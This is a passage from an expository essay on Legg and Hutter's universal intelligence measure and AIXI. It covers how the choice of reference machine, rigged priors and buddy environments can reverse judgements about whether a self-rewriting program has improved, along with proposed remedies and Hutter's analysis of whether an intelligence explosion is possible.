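The proof uses a lookup table. Leike and Hutter discount future rewards, so the discounted rewards after some round k total less than ε. The table lists AIXI's action for every possible history up to round k. It is finite because there are finitely many actions and observations, so a program can contain it. After round k, the program repeats one arbitrary action forever. It therefore matches AIXI through round k and loses at most ε after that.

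With a discount factor of 0.95, a table of AIXI's moves for the first 90 rounds comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score. If each round can return only two different signals, that table has about $10^{27}$ entries, more than all the world's computers could store. Nobody could fill it in either, because there is no general method for working out AIXI's moves. The theorem proves only that such a program exists. A similar argument works for Legg and Hutter's own definition, which has no discounting, because AIXI's expected reward after round k, averaged over all environments, still shrinks towards zero as k grows. A long enough table can therefore score arbitrarily close to AIXI.

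A program could approach the top of the scale by memorising, which makes the measure awkward for judging self-improvement. Legg and Hutter considered this possibility in reply to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every answer. They say that an agent with a very high Υ succeeds in a huge range of environments, and that it makes no difference to them whether it does so by a clever algorithm or a gigantic table.

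I think the reply is fair for complete tables but less convincing for small ones. A program needs little storage to memorise good moves for a handful of the simplest environments, and those carry the most weight. Memorising the perfect moves for X would raise A's score by 0.05, while mastering Y completely would raise it by only 0.025. A tester who sees a jump in Υ should check how many environments contributed to it.

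### Whether a ceiling rules out an intelligence explosion

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks what the ceiling means for the intelligence explosion that Good foresaw. He distinguishes an explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly far beyond the human level, from a singularity, in which it becomes infinite in finite time. He writes that if no agent can score above AIXI, an explosion looks impossible at face value.

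He tests this on two games. In a world where the only activity is tic-tac-toe, the best strategy is easy to learn, and nobody who knows it can improve, however fast their computer. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but that search is infeasible in practice, so players can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it.

Hutter then shows that whether intelligence appears to explode can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose perfect play has intelligence I = 1, and at each time t before 1 the best program has intelligence t. Intelligence then rises steadily toward 1 without exploding. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same programs score 10 at I = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and the score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.901 seems only a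 tiny bit more intelligent than one at 0.9, but the choice is a matter of judgement. Such a change of scale doesn't affect which of two programs ranks higher, but it can change whether the gains appear to be speeding up.

Hutter also suggests that tiny differences in Υ could matter a great deal in a society of agents that are all close to AIXI. They might decide which agents survive or hold power, much as a fraction of a second decides a race, though he admits that the analogy is weak.

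Nobody knows where people stand on the scale. Legg and Hutter thought that much of the human brain is specialised for processing the senses, so a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms. Hutter also considers the possibility that people are already close to the ceiling, in which case machines would be more intelligent than people without being incomprehensible to them. He doubts this but says he cannot rule it out. If people are instead near the bottom, a program could rise so far above them that they would experience an intelligence explosion, even if the scale has a ceiling.

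Because Υ has a ceiling, the gains from a long chain of rewrites must add up to less than 1. A program therefore cannot gain 0.01 per rewrite more than a hundred times, and any acceleration has to end. But the rewrites never have to stop, because no program reaches the ceiling and some come arbitrarily close to it, so for every program there is a better one.

A program's ability can grow without limit even though its score is bounded. Suppose each version of a program can solve mazes twice as large as the previous version could. If the mazes of each size form a separate environment, the weights of all these environments add up to less than 1, so the gain in Υ from each new version must shrink towards zero. A program can also get faster after Υ has stopped rising. Hutter notes that agents at the upper bound could differ only in speed and in how much information they have.

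A real program may stall long before it gets near AIXI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observes that limitations of the starting system could halt recursive self-improvement early, though discussions sometimes assume that it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. Two programs that start out different might therefore stop at different levels.

Limited computing power is another obstacle. Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible in a world with a fixed amount of computing power, even if its inhabitants keep improving their algorithms. Some algorithms that approximate AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues point out that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to gain intelligence steadily.

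## How the choice of reference machine can reverse the verdict

In the example of environments X and Y, A scored 0.206 and B scored 0.178, because the shortest program for X had 2 bits and the shortest for Y had 5. Those lengths depend on the reference machine. On a different machine, Y may have the shorter program, and then B can score higher than A even though neither version's behavior has changed.

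A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Sorting a list takes one line in a language with a built-in sorting command, but in other languages the programmer has to write out the method. Similarly, a reference machine with a chessboard built into its instructions would have short programs for chess environments, so universal intelligence would give those environments a large weight.

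### What the invariance theorem guarantees

A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity, the invariance theorem, limits how far two machines can disagree. Legg and Hutter give the argument. Any universal computer can imitate any other, so there is a program q, a kind of translator, that makes a new machine U′ behave like the old machine U. If p is the shortest program for an object x on U, then q followed by p produces x on U′. Therefore

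$$K_{U'}(x) \le K_U(x) + l(q).$$

The same translator works for every x, so its length l(q) is a constant. A second translator, from U′ to U, gives the matching limit in the other direction. If the longer of the two has c bits, switching machines changes the complexity of any object by at most c bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) includes the translator in one of its definitions of a universal machine, which requires that for every other machine there is a fixed string of bits that makes the universal machine do exactly what that machine would do from then on.

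For long objects this is a strong guarantee. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, which hardly matters when one string needs a million bits and another needs two million. The theorem gives a similar guarantee for prediction. Ray Solomonoff, who introduced the universal prior, used it to predict the next symbol of a sequence. If a deterministic program produces the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. As Leike and Hutter note, changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors, however long the sequence continues.

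A change of reference machine can affect scores much more than it affects complexity, because universal intelligence halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. A shift of $c$ bits changes the weight by a factor of $2^c$, so a 100-bit translator between machines can change it by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

The shift also matters most for the environments that carry the most weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. A constant of 100 bits is enough to reorder all of these simpler environments.

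The theorem does imply that changing machines raises or lowers each weight, and therefore each policy's score, by a factor of at most $2^c$. So A is certain to stay ahead of B if A's score on the old machine is more than $2^{2c}$ times B's. With translators of only 3 bits, that guarantee requires A to score more than 64 times as much as B, whereas in the example A scores 1.16 times as much.

Often no program could meet that condition. Suppose the shortest program for an environment that gives every agent full reward has 10 bits. B then scores at least 1/1,024 from that environment alone, and A, which cannot score above 1, cannot lead by a factor of 1,024. With translators of 5 bits or more, the guarantee would never apply to any pair of versions. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can reverse which of two agents scores higher.

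### The example reversed

Suppose that on the new machine the shortest program for X has 5 bits and the shortest for Y has 2. The values stay the same because they depend only on how A and B act in each environment. As before, assume A and B earn the same everywhere else.

| Environment | New weight | A's value | A's value × weight | B's value | B's value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.019 |
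| Y | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Total | | | 0.075 | | 0.244 |

B now scores more than three times as much as A. Each complexity has changed by 3 bits, which the invariance theorem allows if the translators between the reference machines are at least 3 bits long.

The verdict changes long before the two program lengths have traded places. B wins once Y has more than two sevenths of X's weight, which happens exactly when

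$$K(Y) - K(X) < \log_2 3.5 \approx 1.8.$$

On the old machine, Y's program was 3 bits longer than X's. If X's program had stayed at 2 bits and Y's had shrunk from 5 bits to 3, B would already have won by 0.263 to 0.225, so a 2-bit change in the length of one program can reverse the verdict on whether the rewrite was an improvement.

All sensible reference machines may rank two very different environments in the same order of complexity. But an environment's complexity is fixed only up to the constant c, so a 3-bit difference between X and Y means nothing unless the translators between the candidate machines are shorter than 3 bits. Real translators are programs that interpret one computer's language on another, and they are usually far longer.

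### A machine built for one environment

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, showed that the choice of reference machine can badly distort the score. His paper *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008; shorter version 2009) takes any ordinary universal machine and any environment μ, and builds a new universal machine on which μ provides almost the whole score.

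The new machine runs μ when its program is the single bit 1. If the program starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine skips them and runs the rest as the old machine would. If it starts with between one and n zeros followed by a 1, the machine runs forever without producing anything. So μ has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs n + 1 zeros before its old program, so the others have a total weight of less than $2^{-n}$. Each agent then scores half its value in μ, plus an amount smaller than $2^{-n}$. A large enough n makes the contribution of the other environments arbitrarily small.

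When n = 10, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.45 on the machine built for Y, while A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.3 on the machine built for X. These figures leave out less than 0.001 from each score. Both machines are universal, since either can run anything the old one could, using a string of 11 zeros as the translator.

Hibbard (2014) writes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that someone who chooses the right reference machine can make every agent's score depend almost entirely on its value in one environment of their choice. He concluded that Legg and Hutter's measure is biased unless something restricts the choice of machine. Legg and Hutter had already suggested preferring simple machines. Legg and Veness accept that problematic machines exist, though small modifications to their own machine left their results qualitatively the same.

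Hibbard also pointed out that, whatever the reference machine, a finite number of environments determine all but a tiny part of the score. A lucky early move in a few simple environments can therefore give a weak agent a lead that a stronger agent cannot make up with good play in difficult ones. This matters for self-improvement because a rewrite can change a program's opening move by accident.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) presents the dependence on the machine more favorably, as a reflection of the many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess ability could choose a machine on which chess environments are the easiest to program. This is reasonable if they state that purpose in advance. But the measure then depends on a human choice of what matters, which Legg and Hutter had turned to the theory of computation to avoid.

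### Why no measure can do without some bias

Hibbard tried a version of the obvious fix, which is to favour no environment, and found that every agent received the same score.

Hibbard's alternative measure replaces programs with finite state machines. A finite state machine has a fixed number of internal states, and for each state and action it specifies the next state, an observation and a reward. Hibbard gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, and sets a lower and an upper limit on that number. This leaves only finitely many environments, so the weights don't have to shrink as environments become more complex, and he could give complex environments more weight than simple ones. He saw some merit in doing so, since a longer program is arguably a harder test.

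He then adds the condition that a machine never returns to a state it has left, and proves that every agent scores exactly the average of the possible rewards. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, then A, B, a random agent and AIXI all score 0.5.

The proof pairs up machines that serve as environments. For every machine that gives a reward of 0 for a particular action in a particular state, there is another that gives a reward of 1 and is otherwise identical. An agent can reach the state only once, and both machines behave the same way until then, so it cannot know which one it is in. Its average reward for that action over the pair is 0.5. The same holds for every state and action, so no way of choosing actions beats any other.

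Hibbard defends this condition, which looks artificial, on physical grounds. He argues that by the second law of thermodynamics the universe never returns to exactly the same state, and that a published estimate puts its total information at no more than $10^{90}$ bits, which would make it a finite state machine. But he doesn't recommend the measure. In that collection of environments the past carries no information about the future, so there is nothing to learn, and a program could keep rewriting itself without changing its score.

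Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must favour environments where agents can predict the future from the past. Weighting by program length does this, because short programs tend to produce regular behaviour that an agent can learn. This bias lets universal intelligence distinguish between programs, but it also makes the measure depend on the choice of reference machine.

Hibbard wondered whether some reference machine would also give every agent the same score under Legg and Hutter's own formula. Leike and Hutter later found one, assuming that only the first m rounds count. Every program for this machine begins with m extra bits, one for each round. Suppose there are two actions. If the bit for a round is 0, the machine passes the agent's action to the environment unchanged, and if the bit is 1, it passes the other action instead. All strings of m bits carry equal weight, so whatever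 the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions. The agent's choices therefore don't affect its expected reward, and every policy gets the same score.

Leike and Hutter call this weighting the indifference prior. The machine is universal, but they regard it as unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and would need rebuilding if the agent's lifetime grew.

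### Mixing in one more environment

Hibbard's construction gives the other environments almost no weight. Leike and Hutter use a less drastic method called mixing. They define a universal prior as any weighting that gives every environment a positive weight, sums to at most 1, and lets a program approximate each weight ever more closely from below. Legg and Hutter's weights, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, are one example.

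Now choose any environment ρ and any fraction q below 1. Multiply all the old weights by 1 − q, then add q to the weight of ρ. Every environment still has a positive weight and the total is still at most 1, so the result is another universal prior. On the new prior, the score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon'(\pi) = (1-q)\,\Upsilon(\pi) + q\,V^{\pi}_{\rho}.$$

This is the mixing lemma, and most of their results come from a clever choice of ρ.

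One choice of ρ is an environment in which the first action leads to either full reward forever ("heaven," as Leike and Hutter call it) or none ("hell"). Giving this environment a weight of 0.999 produced the gap in scores between 0.001 and 0.999. Leike (2016) corrects this in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, noting that the gap exists only for deterministic policies. A policy that chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin scores about 0.5, and changing the odds can produce any score between the lowest and the highest.

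Such a prior would make the measure almost insensitive to improvement. The scores of two deterministic versions of a program that make the same first move could not differ by more than 0.001, even if one version were vastly more capable afterwards.

Leike and Hutter apply the same construction to AIXI, which has the highest universal intelligence on the machine that defines it. Suppose the first action AIXI would take leads to zero reward forever (hell), and any other leads to maximum reward forever (heaven). If this environment has weight 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards. In general, for any ε > 0, there is a prior on which AIXI scores at most ε and the best score is at least 1 − ε (their Corollary 14). Hibbard had already suggested a similar environment, which contains a table of AIXI's first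 n moves and gives no reward for them.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter also keep the measure fixed and change AIXI's own prior, so AIXI chooses its actions using one weighting of environments and the tester scores it using another.

In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, always guessing 0 earns 25 cents a round on average, while always guessing 1 earns 50. Leike and Hutter's construction can make AIXI keep guessing 0.

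The construction uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent guesses 0. If the agent ever guesses anything else, it earns nothing from then on. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. With ε = 0.01, an agent that starts with this prior considers ν 100 times as likely as the ordinary mixture.

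While the agent keeps guessing 0, ν and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favor of ν. Only a different guess would reveal whether the threat was real. AIXI calculates that such a guess is worth at most 0.01/1.01, slightly less than 0.01, on a scale where 1 is full reward forever. Guessing 0 is worth about 0.25. AIXI therefore guesses 0 in every round and never learns that guessing 1 would have doubled its reward.

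Leike and Hutter's Theorem 7 shows that for every computable deterministic policy π and every ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's only optimal action is the one π would take, as long as the expected value of continuing with π exceeds ε. They call this the dogmatic prior because the agent follows an arbitrary ideology out of fear of hell. In a bit-prediction game, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still gives the dogmatic prior as its notable example of a prior under which AIXI does not converge to optimal behavior.

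A bad prior can do lasting damage to an agent, although it causes a predictor to make only a constant number of errors. The predictor sees the true next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, so it learns from every error, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. Leike and Hutter attribute the damage to a lack of exploration. AIXI has to rely on its prior at the start, and if the prior leads it to avoid trying things, the prior's bias never goes away.

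Computable policies can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and the dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any of them. So for every reference machine and every ε > 0, some other prior makes AIXI score within ε of the minimum as measured with that machine (Corollary 13, which Leike and Hutter title "Some AIXIs are Stupid").

The other result goes in the opposite direction and applies to any computable policy, including one that does nothing. If the tester uses the dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI built on the same prior has the top score and behaves almost exactly like the policy, so the policy scores within ε of the top (Corollary 15). The top score may itself be well below 1. A do-nothing policy might earn 0.3 on such a prior, and then no other policy would earn much more than 0.3.

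These results undercut any claim that a self-improving program has moved towards the ideal. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of reference machine. If version B imitates AIXI more closely than version A did, it has improved as measured with the reference machine that defines that AIXI, but it may have become worse as measured with another.

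These theorems cover a slightly wider set of environments than Legg and Hutter's, including ones that may stop responding and ones whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. Leike and Hutter also discount later rewards, whereas Legg and Hutter cap the total. These differences do little to protect Legg and Hutter's version. The environment that sends the agent to heaven or hell is easy to compute, and it can stay within the cap by giving a single reward of 1. The threatening environment ν is harder to carry over because it imitates the mixture of all environments, which is not computable. Leike's thesis replaces it with a modified copy of each environment, which behaves like the original until the agent departs from π and then gives no reward. If π and the original are computable, so is the copy.

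### No version is better in every environment

The choice of machine cannot change the verdict in one case, when B does at least as well as A in every environment and better in some. B then scores higher under every universal prior. Economists would say that B Pareto dominates A.

Leike and Hutter prove that if the set contains all computable environments, one version can't beat another in some environment without losing to it in a different one (Theorem 18). If B beats A in some environment, there is a history of actions, observations and rewards that both could produce, after which they act differently. We can build an environment that replays the observations and rewards from that history. At the point where the versions differ, it pays full reward forever to any agent that acts as A does and nothing to any other agent, so A beats B there. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments",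 since each policy has some that reward it over any rival.

Legg and Hutter's game with the ten-dollar notes is an environment of this kind, since the dim player can outlive the sensible one.

The theorem applies even to obvious improvements. Suppose A has a bug that makes it press the wrong button whenever it sees a red light, and B is the same program without the bug. A simple environment can show a red light and reward the wrong button. Leike and Hutter note that a finite state machine can run their buddy environments, so the result also holds for much smaller sets of environments. Leike's thesis extends the theorem to policies that choose actions at random.

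It follows that if versions A and B have different values in at least one environment, then some environment favours A and another favours B. Hibbard's construction turns the first environment into a reference machine on which A scores higher, and the second into one on which B scores higher. Someone who chooses the reference machine after seeing both versions can therefore get either verdict.

The running example leaves out the infinitely many other environments in which two real programs that differ in X and Y will also differ, including buddy environments for each program.

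### The price of a reversal

Changing the reference machine can in principle reverse every verdict, so it helps to know how large a change is needed. The following calculation follows from the mixing lemma but does not appear in Leike and Hutter's paper.

Suppose B scores higher than A by Δ on some reference machine, and that A and B make different first moves. Choose ρ to be the environment that gives full reward for A's first move and nothing for B's. Mix it in with weight q. All the old differences shrink by the factor 1 − q, and A gains q from the new environment, so B's lead becomes

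$$\Upsilon'(B) - \Upsilon'(A) = (1-q)\,\Delta - q.$$

This is negative, and A wins, when

$$q > \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}.$$

For a lead of 0.01, the added environment needs a weight just over 0.0099. Each bit of program length halves the weight, so the program can be at most 6 bits long, which gives a weight of 1/64.

| B's lead over A | Weight needed to reverse it | Longest program with enough weight |
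|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0909 | 3 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 6 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 9 bits |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 13 bits |

Smaller gains are easier to reverse. To reverse a lead of 0.1, the rigged environment must be among the very simplest on the new machine, but for a lead of 0.0001 it can have a 13-bit program and need not stand out.

The same formula applies when A is ahead. On the original machine, A led by about 0.028. If the two versions make different first moves, an environment that favours B's move reverses the verdict once its weight reaches about 0.027, and a 5-bit program for that environment gives it enough weight.

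If A and B first act differently at a later point, the added environment has to bring them to that point before it can reward them differently. Let g be the difference between their values in that environment. The condition becomes q > Δ/(g + Δ), and g is less than 1 if rewards are discounted over time. If the discount factor is 0.95 and the versions act identically for the first 20 rounds, g is at most about 0.36, and reversing a lead of 0.01 takes a weight of about 0.027 instead of 0.0099.

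A reversal is still possible however late the two versions first disagree. Leike and Hutter prove that if two policies agree for the first k rounds, their values in any environment differ by at most the share of discounted reward that remains after round k. A buddy environment can make all of that share depend on the first disagreement. So for deterministic versions, Δ is never greater than the largest available g, and the weight needed for a reversal never exceeds one half. Legg and Hutter's definition has no discounting, so an environment can give no reward until the versions disagree. If the earlier rewards in the history are all zero, g is 1 however late they disagree.

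The verdict on a long chain of rewrites can be fairly secure even when the verdict on each rewrite is doubtful. Suppose a program rewrites itself 50 times and gains 0.01 each time, for a total of 0.5. Adding one environment with a weight of about 0.01 can reverse the verdict on any rewrite that changes the program's first move. To rank the original program above the final version, a single added environment would need a weight of more than one third. The overall verdict therefore helps someone who asks whether the program has improved, but it doesn't help the program if it must decide, one rewrite at a time, which changes to keep.

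The calculation gives the weight that is enough to reverse the verdict in the worst case, when somebody picks the added environment to favour A or B. An ordinary change of machine alters all the weights at once, and some of those changes will favour A and others B. Their effects may largely cancel, but no theorem guarantees it. The weight needed for a reversal also does not show how often the verdict will flip between two machines that nobody designed to reverse it.

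Legg and Hutter expected such flips to be rare where it mattered. They thought that switching from one simple reference machine to another would have only a minor effect on highly intelligent agents, which can deal with a wide range of environments. They also reported that the order of their simple agents, from the random one to the one that plans two rounds ahead, was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. But each of those agents has an ability that the previous one lacks. Successive versions of a self-improving program are usually much closer together, so even a minor effect on their scores can make a small improvement look like a decline.

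## Restricting the choice of machine, or doing without one

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that was formal, objective and practical. Their measure isn't objective if the choice of reference machine can change whether a rewrite counts as an improvement. Researchers have looked for reasons to prefer some machines over others, and for ways to compare agents without measuring program lengths.

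### Small machines

Legg and Hutter suggested using a simple machine. One can make "simple" precise by limiting the number of states and symbols in a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. With 4 states and 6 symbols, the table has 24 entries. Each entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state (or a stop), which makes 60 possibilities per entry, so about 142 bits are enough to describe the whole table. Legg and Veness similarly chose a very small programming language for AIQ.

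A table that small has no room for a complicated environment. For example, if a machine has a one-bit program for an environment containing a million random bits, those million bits must be in its table. A size limit therefore rules out the machines that Hibbard's method builds for complicated environments.

Limiting the machine's size does much less to reduce the influence of simple environments. The rule "full reward if the first move is 0, otherwise nothing" takes only a few bits to describe, and an environment like that can reverse a verdict on whether a program has improved. More than $10^{42}$ different machine tables have 4 states and 6 symbols. Most of them are not universal, but which of two simple rules has the shorter program may still vary among those that are. The limit also depends on how size is measured, since a notation without states or tapes would give a different list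 of simplest machines.

### Short translators

Another remedy is to start from a machine that everyone accepts and allow only machines that can imitate it, and be imitated by it, using a short translator. This requirement is meant to stop anyone from giving very short programs to complicated and unusual environments. Leike and Hutter discuss it and derive upper bounds on the length of the translators for two rigged machines of their own. One produces the dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy π unless it expects less than ε from doing so. The other gives every policy the same score over a lifetime of m rounds.

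| Rigged machine | Bits to run the ordinary machine on it | Bits to run it on the ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, rounded up | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + a constant |
| Indifferent | $m$ | $K(U) + K(m)$ + a constant |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes the ordinary machine U imitate itself.

The dogmatic machine needs only a short translator to imitate the ordinary one, 7 bits when ε = 0.01 and 20 bits when ε is one in a million. A limit on the length of this translator would have to be extremely tight to exclude the dogmatic machine.

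The number of bits needed in the other direction depends on the policy. If π needs a long program, K(π) is large and a limit could exclude its dogmatic machine. But "always guess 0" is a bad policy with a very short program, so its dogmatic machine needs few bits beyond the fixed terms in the table. A limit low enough to exclude that machine would probably exclude many ordinary machines as well.

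The requirement works better against the indifferent machine, which needs a translator of up to 1,000 bits for a lifetime of 1,000 rounds.

Even when the translators between two machines are very short, the machines can rank A and B differently. In the running example, A earns 0.8 in X and 0.2 in Y, while B earns 0.6 in X and 0.9 in Y. On the first machine, the shortest programs for X and Y were 2 and 5 bits long, and A won. With one-bit translators in each direction, the lengths on another machine could be 3 and 4 bits, and B would win there by 0.131 to 0.113.

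Leike and Hutter themselves object that the requirement only moves the choice of machine, since someone must still choose the one from which everyone measures the translators. A tester who starts from the dogmatic machine will find it acceptable, because a machine needs no translator to simulate itself.

### An average over all machines

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid choosing a machine by averaging over all of them. He starts with an ordinary computer and a string s of a million random bits, which almost certainly has no short program on that computer. Then, much as Hibbard did, he builds a bad computer that prints s when its input is 0 and treats any input beginning with 1 as a program for the ordinary computer.

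The bad computer can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary one needs a description of s, about a million bits long, to imitate the bad one. Müller reasoned that unnatural computers are hard to imitate, so a process in which computers imitate each other at random should rarely reach them.

The process feeds a computer random bits, one at a time. After each bit, the computer behaves like some other computer, so each bit moves the process from one computer to the next. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal computer, the process takes that step. It moves from the bad computer to the ordinary one at once, but returning takes about a million particular bits in a row. If the share of time spent at each computer settled to a fixed distribution, those shares could serve as weights for averaging over computers.

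Müller proved that no such distribution exists. His proof constructs an endless series of universal computers $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ in which $M_i$ reads i bits. If all of them are 0 it turns into an ordinary computer, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the beginning, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. A process that starts at $M_1$ therefore has a chance of about 29% of never leaving:

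$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-i}\right) \approx 0.289.$$

Müller compares these computers to a virus because each one mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself. In the long run, the probability of finding the process at any particular computer falls to zero, so these probabilities can't be used as weights.

Smaller collections of computers can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, any computer that reads a certain string of bits turns into one fixed universal computer, so the process keeps returning to that computer. But the distribution's weights depend on the string and the universal computer, and people have to choose both.

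Müller also argues that every other attempt must fail in the same way, because one can always rename the objects that the programs describe. Swapping the names of the outputs by some computable rule turns any acceptable collection of computers into another with equally good properties. In the running example, swapping the names of X and Y gives X the 5-bit program and Y the 2-bit one, which is the change that made B win.

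### Evidence and symmetry

A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, suggests measuring how powerful an agent will be in our universe by starting with the universal prior and updating it on data from our universe. The update would remove weight from environments that contradict the data, but environments that fit the data equally well would keep their old ratio of weights. If X and Y fit equally well, X still has eight times the weight of Y, and a different starting machine still gives a different ratio.

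A commenter on the post quotes a definition that measures an agent's ability relative to stated distributions over goals and environments. An "efficient" version divides the result by the computing resources used, so a rewrite that only saves time would raise the score. However, someone has to supply the distributions.

One could also judge a machine by how it scores particular agents. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) allow punishments as well as rewards. Each agent has a "dual", which acts as the agent would if rewards and punishments were swapped. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, and it seems reasonable to give such an agent a score of 0. Alexander and colleagues prove that a measure gives 0 to every self-dual agent exactly when it always gives an agent and its dual opposite scores, and they propose this symmetry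 as a desirable property of a reference machine.

Symmetry would block the easiest kind of rigging, although Alexander and colleagues don't discuss this use of it. Suppose somebody adds an environment that rewards A's first move. To keep the measure symmetric, they could add an equally weighted mirror-image environment that punishes that move, so that the reward and punishment cancel.

A more careful rigger could still favor A by using an environment that begins with a small reward and then rewards A's particular response to it. The mirror image begins with a small punishment and punishes the same response. If A responds differently to reward and punishment, as a program that learns from them sometimes must, it gets the further reward and avoids the further punishment. If B responds to the initial reward in another way, it gets no further reward. So many machines could pass the symmetry test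 and still lead to different rankings of A and B.

The alternative is to stop looking for the right machine and treat intelligence as relative to the machine used. Leike and Hutter credit this view to *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World*, a 2014 paper in which Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter also anticipated that a bad machine could have drastic consequences. On this view, "B scores higher than A on machine U" is a definite statement that other people can check. It is useful only if the tester named U before looking at A and B, and two groups that use different machines can't compare their results.

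### Requiring several machines to agree

A tester who doubts that any single machine is right can declare a family of machines in advance, and accept B only if it scores higher than A on every one of them. Here is the running example on three machines, with A and B earning the same in all other environments:

| Program for X | Program for Y | A's score | B's score | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
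| 2 bits | 5 bits | 0.206 | 0.178 | A |
| 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.106 | 0.103 | A |
| 3 bits | 4 bits | 0.113 | 0.131 | B |

If the family contains only the machines on which Y's program has 5 bits, A scores higher on all of them and the tester can say that B is worse. If it contains all three machines, the results conflict. The tester keeps A, because the rule requires agreement, but has no grounds for saying that B is worse.

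If B leads under every machine on the list, it also leads under any average of their weightings, because scores are sums of weighted values.

If B beats A on every machine and C beats B on every machine, then C beats A on every machine, so the rule ranks programs consistently. But two programs that can't be ranked against a third can sometimes be ranked against each other. Suppose A scores 0.50 on each of two machines, B scores 0.60 and 0.45, and C scores 0.55 on both. The rule can't rank B against A or C, yet it ranks C above A. A program that tests one rewrite at a time would reject B, and if C can arise only as an edit to B, the program will never find C.

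The size of the family matters a great deal. With all universal machines in it, the rule never accepts anything, since every version beats any differing rival in some environment. With one machine, it is ordinary universal intelligence. In between, the mixing formula turns the rule into a simple margin. Let the family contain every weighting that takes a fraction q of the weight away from the original environments, in equal proportion, and gives it to any others. Turning round the earlier condition for a reversal shows that B is certain to stay ahead if its lead Δ satisfies

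$$\Delta > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The lead must exceed about 0.0101 for q = 0.01 and about 0.111 for q = 0.1. The tester still has to choose q and an original machine, but can state both in one line, so readers can see how much rigging the verdict would survive.

However, the rule rejects many real improvements. A program that improves by 0.001 at a time will never pass a margin of 0.01, however many such steps it could have taken. Comparing each candidate with the last accepted version doesn't solve this, because the program never adopts the small gains that later ones would build on.

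### What is true for every weighting

A few facts about rewrites do not depend on the machine. Alexander and colleagues consider a program that randomly chooses one of several agents at the start and then acts as that agent permanently. They show how to write this program as a single policy, even in a theory where agents have no memory apart from the history. The policy assigns a probability to being each agent and updates these probabilities from its own past actions. In every environment, its expected reward is the weighted average of the agents' expected rewards.

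An even mixture of A and B scores the average of their two scores, whatever the weights of the environments. It scores 0.192 on the original machine and 0.159 on the machine with X and Y swapped. A rewrite that tosses a coin between two earlier versions can therefore never beat the better of them. To do that, it has to choose between them based on what it observes.

Alexander and colleagues also show that randomness inside a program brings no advantage by itself. If an agent is a strict local maximum, meaning that every slightly different agent scores lower, then it never chooses between actions at random in any situation it can reach. The proof uses the same averaging. If an agent tosses a coin somewhere, shifting the odds slightly in each direction gives two new agents. The original is an even mixture of these two, so they can't both score lower.

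Universal intelligence equals a policy's value in a single mixture of all the environments. Alexander and colleagues also show that, up to a constant factor, the same is true of any measure that adds up expected rewards with fixed weights, as long as rewards are never negative. People who disagree about the reference machine are therefore disagreeing about which single environment to evaluate the programs in.

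This is consistent with a lemma in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, where Samuel Alexander shows that no single deterministic environment is a good test. For any agent, one can build another that replays the first agent's actions in that environment, ignores everything it observes, and earns exactly the same reward. But the mixture environment is random, so replaying the right moves for one draw will usually fail in the next.

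### Letting the environments vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* also offers a way to compare two agents, A and B, without assigning weights to environments. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever agent earns more in it, or for a tie. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that any method meeting some modest conditions lets one voter decide everything. With infinitely many voters, other methods also meet those conditions, and each corresponds to an ultrafilter.

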